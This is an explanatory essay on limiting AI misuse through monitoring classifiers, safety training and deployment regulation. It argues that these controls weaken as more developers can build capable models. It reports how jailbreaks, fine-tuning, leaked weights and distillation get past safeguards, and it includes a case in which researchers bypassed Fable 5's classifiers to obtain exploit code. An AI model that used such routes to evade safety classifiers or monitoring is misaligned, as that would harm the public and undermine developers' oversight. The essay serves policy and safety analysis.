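# Monitoring, deployment regulation and safety training as controls on AI misuse across many developers

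## How the three controls work and who has to apply them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example to break into a computer network, defraud people, get help with a biological weapon or make sexual abuse imagery. The most capable models are general-purpose, so a model that can explain a chemistry lecture or repair a company's software also contains much of the knowledge that a poisoner or a hacker would want. Companies that supply these models need a way to stop harmful uses without blocking ordinary ones, and a few governments have begun to write requirements into law.

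Most efforts to limit AI misuse rely on three controls. *Input-output monitoring* means automatic or human checks on users' requests and the model's answers, in order to block, record or investigate them. *Safety training* changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests or lacks the dangerous knowledge. *Deployment regulation* consists of legal rules or orders on whether, how and to whom a company may release a model. A company has to run the checks and do the training, and a government can bind only the companies within its reach. For this reason, some argue that all three controls weaken as more organisations learn to build capable models.

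### A harmful request to a hosted model

If someone asks a chatbot for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), several checks can prevent a useful answer, provided the chatbot runs on a hosted model. People can reach a hosted model only through servers that its developer (the organisation that trained it) or a chosen partner controls. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a full set of these checks for an imaginary developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, run much the same kind of system in practice.

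The request first goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests or answers into allowed and blocked. In Clymer and colleagues' design, an input classifier checks every request, immediately rejects harmful ones and logs each rejection.

A classifier learns from examples what is allowed and what is not. Anthropic starts with rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not help with making Schedule 1 chemicals (a treaty category that includes nerve agents). The company generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. If the rules turn out to be flawed, it can rewrite them, generate new examples and train the classifier again. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company did this for its Fable 5 model.

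Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited and easy to classify. Most of the difficulty is with dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, ask for much the same help as real intruders do. They differ in who they are and who authorised the work, but a classifier has little besides the conversation to judge this from. Wherever the developer sets the boundary, the classifier will block some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some harmful ones. With Fable 5, Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback, instead of refusing them outright.

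Checking everything also takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI checks in two stages, presumably for this reason. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about dangerous areas of biology, chemistry or hacking. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then classifies the answer using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

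If the ransomware request gets past the input check, the model may still refuse it. Developers teach refusal largely by having people score the model's answers, with refusals to write ransomware scoring higher than compliance, and training the model towards answers that score well. They also use adversarial training, in which they build attacks meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so they have to keep patching the model as attackers look for new ways to make it fail.

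OpenAI added two safeguards for Astra. It trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. It also trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

All of this leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model. Some developers try to limit that knowledge, either by removing harmful material from the training data or with "unlearning" algorithms that suppress a capability after the model has learned it. Both methods can also make the model less useful for legitimate work that needs the same knowledge.

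If the model does start to write the ransomware, the arrangement Clymer and colleagues describe uses an output classifier to check the request and the answer together. This helps catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. OpenAI also checks patterns in the model's internal computations while the model is still writing. If those patterns suggest that harmful text will follow, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The system then resumes the answer or stops it for good.

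The last two steps apply to whole accounts. Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns, such as an automated propaganda operation. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then watch the account more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Clymer and colleagues also list reporting the worst cases to the authorities and checking identity at sign-up so that a banned user cannot easily return under another name.

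Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). Users filed about 36,000 appeals in the same period, and the company reversed about 1,500 bans. One person can open several accounts, so the number of people banned may be lower. A ban at one company also does not stop anyone from signing up at another.

### The same request to a downloaded model

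An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model at home. If the ransomware request goes to such a model on the user's own computer, most of the steps above no longer happen. There is no input or output check unless the user installs one, and no company has a record of the conversation or an account to review or ban. The refusal remains because training put it into the weights, as do any gaps in knowledge that the developer left there on purpose.

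A user can also undo a model's safety training through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on additional data. People mostly use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a language or a job. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but one skilled person can publish an altered model for everyone else to use. The same update describes numerous open-weight models that people have altered to perform harmful tasks or to switch safeguards off. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

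Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, but copies survive elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think that removal is a significant barrier to casual offenders. The host of a model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which people may not install.

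Open-weight models can still be monitored. A company that runs one on its own servers and sells access to it can add classifiers, keep logs and ban customers, if it chooses to or its government requires it. Conversely, some of a hosted model's abilities can be transferred to another developer's model through *distillation*, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The original developer's classifiers do not cover the student model.

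Open weights also have large benefits, which anyone considering a restriction has to weigh. Researchers with little money can study and adapt a capable model, speakers of neglected languages can tune one to their needs, and a hospital or law firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines.

### What the law can require

Deployment rules seldom act on a request directly. They mostly oblige a company to do something about its model, and much of what they ask for falls under four headings:

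- **Testing.** The developer has to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before or after release and reduce the risks that it finds.
- **Staged release.** The model goes to progressively larger groups, so that problems can surface while few people have access.
- **Withdrawal.** A government orders a company to stop offering a model. A host can comply by switching off its servers, but no order can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.
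- **Reporting.** The company has to publish its safety procedures or notify officials of serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A 2025 code of practice spells out what developers of the most advanced models should do, including running evaluations, maintaining information security and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail what such laws had changed.

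Much of the practice began as company policy. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. Most of those commitments were voluntary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a release staged under the company's own framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. The main argument for putting such rules into law is that a company can relax the rules it sets for itself.

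### Who holds which control

Four roles matter, and an organisation often fills more than one. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, train their own models and also run them for the public.

| Role | What it does | Controls in its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Safety training, testing before release, the choice between hosting and publishing the weights |
| Host | Runs the model for users, whether or not it trained the model | Input and output checks, account review, bans, withdrawal |
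| Business building on a model | Puts someone else's model into its own product | Its own filters and logs, knowledge of its own customers |
| User | Sends the requests | None over a hosted model; all of the host's controls over a downloaded one |

The third role, which is easy to overlook, belongs to businesses that build apps on a hosted model. The host may see a single stream of requests from a business and not know which of its customers sent a request about ransomware. Cutting off the whole app would punish everybody else who uses it. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person. Anthropic advises businesses to store an ID with every request but lets them decide whether to pass on user IDs; a business that breaks the usage rules can lose access altogether.

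Legal duties can fall on any of these roles, though rules about testing and safety frameworks mostly apply to the developer. Responsibility is harder to trace when an open-weight model has been altered, because the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards and the site that offers the download may all be different. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm.

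### How well safeguards work, and what they cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest recent assessment of these safeguards, guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the technical safeguards are useful and improving, but that none reliably prevents harmful behaviour in every setting. Safeguards are therefore layered, an approach called "defence-in-depth", so that one layer may catch what another misses. The success rate of one common type of attack fell across major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

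Newer models resist jailbreaks better. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were tested without the classifiers that protect the public versions. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat older models, but half of them came from an attacking system that wasn't used in Astra's training. Four outside firms also attacked Astra with its other safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still expects that some broadly effective jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

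These results are from one developer's hosted model, and developers differ widely in which safeguards they apply and how much they disclose. Bengio and colleagues also see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model, and they estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Any control can be judged by how much misuse it catches and how much it hinders legitimate users, and improving one often worsens the other. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. In cybersecurity, the burden falls heavily on defenders, who often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how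 urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved building such a demonstration under its standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access. Trusted access gives looser safeguards or stronger models to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, so most of the remaining burden falls on defenders who have not been through the check.

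A control's reach is harder to measure than its cost, because a refusal rate describes only one model. Someone whose request Astra refuses can try another company's model or download one, which is called *displacement*. The *coverage* of a control is the share of potential misuse that it reaches across all available models. A safeguard that blocks nearly all misuse of one model may still have low coverage if other models will fulfill the same requests.

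## The argument that these controls weaken as more developers can build capable models

These controls are easiest to apply widely when only a few companies can build a capable model, because only those few have to adopt them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the number of such companies will not stay small. They call monitoring, deployment regulation and safety training "capability-modifying interventions" because all three change what AI can do or who can use it.

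Their first premise is that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, so more organisations can afford it. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

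As the number of developers grows, their decisions about safety vary more. Some will leave out safeguards, for instance because safeguards can make a product worse. The French developer Mistral released some models without them so that users could work on moderation themselves. A government can require safeguards at home, but Bernardi and colleagues expect some other countries to remain more permissive.

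Safeguards can also fail after a developer adds them, through jailbreaks or through fine-tuning by someone who has the model's weights. Sometimes people get the weights through a leak, as in 2023, when Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request and someone posted it online a week later.

The last premise is that the controls block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model with less knowledge of virology is also less useful to scientists who fight diseases.

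Only part of this argument depends on the number of developers. Jailbreaks, theft and lost benefits would be problems even if one company made every model. But when there are more developers, somebody has to persuade or compel each of them to adopt the controls. If a rule covers every model above a fixed level of ability, falling costs will bring ever smaller organisations under it, and perhaps eventually individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider such broad regulation impractical and undesirable. They conclude that society will need other protections in addition to these controls.

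### Why training gets cheaper, and who benefits

Bernardi and colleagues base their economic argument on *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Training costs fall because chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years as chips improved. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with fewer calculations. Training a program to classify the photos in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

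Pilz and colleagues write this as a simple formula:

*p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts that money into a number of calculations, and *f*ₐ converts the calculations into the model's performance, *p*. Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given *p* takes less money and more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same improvements let a developer who spends a fixed *i* build a better model, which they call the *performance effect*.

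Suppose a model becomes able to do something dangerous once its performance passes a certain level. A company with a huge budget reaches that level first. After further improvements a mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually an individual does. By then the performance effect of those same improvements has taken the big company well past that level, possibly to new dangerous capabilities that nobody else can yet reproduce.

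This simple version wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The largest companies have raised their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But a small group that could never afford to train a leading model can download, pay to use or steal one.

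Recent estimates of the access effect are high and very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level with the least computing power. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

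Multiplying Epoch's two figures gives a rough estimate of how quickly training costs fall. A capability that costs $100 million to train this year would cost about $7 million next year on the best guess, or about $34 million if software improves only twofold. Either way, many more organisations could afford it within a few years.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the contribution of key innovations by removing them one at a time, and surveyed the literature for the rest. Together, the innovations they examined accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the remainder seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow.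 In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Better training data, which probably explains another large part of recent progress, is easier for a small developer to copy, especially if it can generate the data with someone else's model.

Meanwhile, Epoch finds that the cost of training the most advanced models rises 3.5-fold a year.

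### How many developers there are

The 2024 count of 29 organisations doesn't seem to have been updated, but counts of models have risen steeply. Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps it takes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than was used to train GPT-3. An earlier Epoch survey, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, had listed 81, almost half with downloadable weights.

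Far fewer models are near the top in training compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. They came from 12 developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI made eight of the models. A developer usually decides on safeguards for all its models together, so the rising number of models overstates how many separate decisions are being made.

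The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will probably keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. They extrapolated how much computing power the world will spend on training and how developers will divide it between large and small models. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of that total the largest run will use.

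### Two illustrations

Two invented examples show how the number of developers can matter. Their figures are for illustration and are not estimates of anything.

If several developers can supply the same dangerous capability, and each independently applies an effective control with probability 0.95, the chance that they all do so is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of developers. That chance is 0.77 with 5 developers, just under a half with 14, and 0.21 with 30. For a 95% chance that all 30 apply an effective control, each would have to do so with a probability of about 99.8%.

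The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that developers act independently. A law or a shared industry standard can lead many developers to adopt a safeguard at once, which makes full coverage more likely than the example suggests. Competition can have the opposite effect if each company drops a safeguard because its rivals have. The example also counts a single gap as a failure, although a gap does no harm until misusers find it and the model behind it is good enough for their purposes.

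In the second example, a hundred people try to misuse a model, and each would do one unit of harm if they succeeded. A control stops 95 of them. Of those 95, a share *d* switch to a model that lacks the control and has a fraction *c* of the original's capability. If harm is proportional to capability, the control averts 95(1 − *dc*) of the 100 units of harm.

| Share who switch (*d*) | Other model 60% as capable (*c* = 0.6) | Other model 90% as capable (*c* = 0.9) |
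|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| 0.9 | 43.7 | 18.1 |

When half of the people the control stops switch to a much weaker model, it still averts about two-thirds of the harm. When nine in ten switch to a model that is nearly as good, it averts less than a fifth, even though the company would record the same 95% success rate in both cases. In the second case, raising the success rate to 99% would increase the harm averted only from 18.1% to 18.8%. If the success rate stayed at 95% but only half switched, the harm averted would rise to 52.3%.

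Harm is often not proportional to capability. If an attack requires a minimum level of skill, a model 60% as capable may fall short, so that misusers who switch to it do no harm, or it may be good enough for them to do full harm. The example also assumes that switching takes no money or effort and gives nobody another chance to catch the misuser.

### What the controls cost everyone else

A control does less good when misuse moves to other developers' models, but it burdens legitimate users as soon as it starts. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and suggests judging it by two ratios.

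The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. It depends on the number of uses of each kind and the average harm or benefit per use. The *targetedness ratio* compares how strongly a control affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use. It depends on how often the control correctly identifies misuse, how often it mistakenly blocks legitimate use, and how much difference it makes in each case. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a control prevents for each unit of benefit it destroys.

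Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is misuse and that it does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then about 0.1, so the model does more good than harm even without a filter. A filter that blocks 90% of misuse and 1% of ordinary requests has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product of the two ratios is 9, so the filter is clearly worth having. But if 90% of the blocked misusers switch to a model that is 90% as capable, the product falls to about 1.7. Legitimate users can switch too, which would reduce the amount of good lost to the filter.

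Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, when more information is available. A developer sees little more than the conversation, whereas the police can investigate what a user did with the answer. The developer's limited view also makes phishing a hard case. A fraudulent email written for one victim can look much like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write such emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too.

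They still think that restrictions on a model's capabilities, even fairly blunt ones, are sometimes justified. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of the paper, list three conditions that strengthen the case:

- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Measures at later stages would not be effective enough by themselves.
- There is a way to restrict the capability that mostly spares legitimate users.

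Not all three conditions have to hold. An app built only to make nude images of people without their consent has little legitimate use to protect, so the first condition may be enough. Chemical weapons meet the first two. It is hard to protect a population against a new toxin, and punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't undo the deaths.

### Whether the leaders' head start is enough

Pilz and colleagues' own model suggests a reply to the pessimistic argument. If the largest developers discover dangerous capabilities first, they can warn governments and use their better models for defence before anyone else catches up. In cybersecurity, for instance, an advanced model could find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. On this view, it matters less that controls on any one capability eventually stop working, as long as they last until the defences are ready.

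How well leading developers can use stronger models to defend against misuse of weaker ones depends on the kind of harm. Some technologies favor the attacker. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when further progress stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would hardly matter. If some kinds of misuse also stop benefiting from better models at some point, smaller developers will eventually reach that point too.

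The head start may also be short. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate may still be right, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and be weaker at hacking. Either way, the time available for defence looks more like months than years, and Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models in 2026 at four months.

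A related reply is that only a few organisations will ever reach the frontier, so governments can concentrate on those. There is good evidence that only a few will. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

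Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. They can copy published ideas, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. They can also train on a leading model's outputs, which may mean they need several times less computing power. Epoch tentatively concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it.

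Misuse, though, often doesn't require a model as capable as the leading ones. Training on a rival's outputs saves far more effort when a developer wants only a narrow set of skills, and a criminal may want just one. Some dangerous programs have never needed much computing power. In 2021 two researchers used a modified drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and it produced over 40,000 candidates in a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. A limit on who can train the largest models would have made no difference. A single organisation can also spread a general capability to everybody by publishing its model's weights.

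Concentration helps most with new capabilities that appear only in the largest models. Pilz and colleagues similarly claim only that oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

### Whether blocked users switch

The second illustration depends heavily on *d*, the share of blocked users who move to another model, which nobody seems to have measured systematically. It is surely below 1, because some people try something harmful on impulse, don't know which other models would help, or lack the hardware and skill to run one. Anderljung and Hazell likewise argue that although a determined group might train its own program to design toxins, it is still worthwhile to reduce the number of people who can cause harm.

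Switching can also take a misuser time and money. If the next model is also hosted, its host has another chance to notice the misuse and ban the account.

Misusers who switch to another model are unlikely to be typical, however. A professional criminal group has more reason than a curious teenager to look for one, and more ability to run it. If a tenth of misusers cause most of the harm and nearly all of that tenth switch, a control can stop the large majority of misusers but prevent only a small part of the harm. A control's effect depends on how much of the harm moves to other models, which a count of banned accounts doesn't measure. The same control might work well against harassment by amateurs but poorly against organised fraud.

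### Rules for the models nearest the frontier

Regulators can avoid overseeing a growing number of developers by changing which models the rules cover. Some current laws cover every model above a fixed size, but a rule could cover only models close in size to the largest one yet trained. Bernardi and colleagues accept that this may remain more feasible than using a fixed threshold.

Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify between 2025 and 2028, with almost no growth, while the number above any fixed threshold would rise faster each year. Epoch's median projection for a similar group is 11 in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

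But a rule like this keeps the workload steady by no longer covering older capabilities. Epoch finds that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. If a given capability also needs ten times less computing power each year, then after only about seven months a developer could match today's largest model and stay outside the rule. Any capability that made that model dangerous would still be dangerous. Relative rules are therefore useful for learning about new risks early, but they are poor at containing those risks once they spread.

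### Preparing society for what gets through

Bernardi and colleagues' own remedy is *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They compare it to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build for a warmer climate. They divide it into three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write personalised phishing emails to a company's staff:

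- **Avoidance** makes the misuse harder or less attractive. The company can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of the criminal's reach, and the threat of punishment may deter some attempts.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff can learn to recognise phishing, and the company can require a second person's approval for access to its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company might keep some false documents on its servers, for example, so that a thief can't tell which information is real.

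The same approach works for larger threats. Hospitals with backup power can cope better with an attack on the electricity grid, and cities can practise restarting it. Companies that make DNA or chemicals to order can screen their orders, which would make it harder to turn an AI-designed toxin or pathogen into a weapon. None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used, so they don't weaken when attackers switch to another developer's model. They also don't restrict legitimate users of AI, although some have drawbacks, such as less privacy.

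Society often adapts slowly. Governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and AI capabilities can spread within a year. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society more time to adapt. This need for time makes the older controls more useful than their falling coverage would suggest. Even a control that works for only six months can be worthwhile if hospitals and software companies use that time well.

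Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", emphasize adaptation even more. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against making it an overriding goal to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. In their view, AI has no such physical bottleneck, and restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. For longer delays, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license each release, which would give them lasting power over what people may build and publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could then undo these controls, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

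Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems, and software became safer as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that at one point teenagers could knock major websites offline. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk today, and accept that limits on access may help in the short run.

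The analogy is weaker for biology. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes far longer. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. This is probably right for now, but it also supports strict controls on the few capabilities that would replace that skill, at least until the other barriers are stronger.

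The larger difficulty is political. A government can restrict a model with one order to one company, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has so far done little of this.

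## Claude Fable 5: monitoring a single hosted model

Even if monitoring can't cover every model, it may work well on the models it does cover. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a good test because Anthropic has plenty of money and staff, and it and a few cloud partners control every server that runs the model. Anthropic also had a strong reason to make monitoring work. In April it had given a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, and said it hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

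Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards switched off, and only vetted organisations can use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, so comparing them shows what the safeguards do.

### How the safeguards work

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and searches past conversations for signs of misuse, but the main new safeguard is a set of classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and some of the engineering behind leading language models. The classifiers for the last two are meant to slow down other developers, who might release similar models without such safeguards.

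Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic gives two reasons for blocking more. It worries about well-funded groups that want help with risky research, and its models can now do more laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

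The classifiers are trained using the kind of written constitution described earlier. They check the model's answers and everything it reads, including requests, files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything about biology or hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

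Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a *safety margin*. If requests are ordered from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, the blocking starts some way before the ambiguous ones in the middle, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

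The margin lets the classifiers block a harmful request even when it looks somewhat safer than it is. It also limits the harm from many jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a user past the boundary but only into the margin, where requests are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them.

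At launch, every fallback went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. The fallback makes a mistaken block less annoying, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. It also limits what someone can gain by misusing Fable 5. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, whereas Mythos 5 is far ahead of both.

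### The 2025 prototype

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published the basic method in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, mostly about chemical weapons, and invited people to attack the protected model. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model. But this first version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

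The second version was more practical. Its classifiers cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a week-long public contest in February 2025, four participants got past every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a system that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of a simpler classifier that reads the whole conversation. These systems had a narrow target, whereas Fable 5's classifiers cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, so neither refusal rate indicates how often Fable 5's classifiers block harmless requests.

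### How Fable 5 held up

Before the launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of hacking tests with the fallback switched off, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress. Those tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards, but others did. One outside firm sent harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the firm added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in over 1,000 hours.

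That is about six months of full-time work for one person, which a criminal group or a government could easily exceed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice an attempt before anyone uses one widely.

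Within days, Amazon researchers found a less serious bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to impose an export-control order that temporarily took both models offline.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work.

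Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, because its product was offline. But Amazon and the government also reviewed the evidence, and a comparison with models that anyone can use is fairly easy to check. The conclusion also weakens the case for the safeguard, because blocking a task in Fable 5 prevents very little misuse if a rival's model can do the task equally well. The block is then useful mainly as a buffer around the more dangerous tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

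Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it isn't an estimate of how often the classifiers stop misuse in general. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't give their results.

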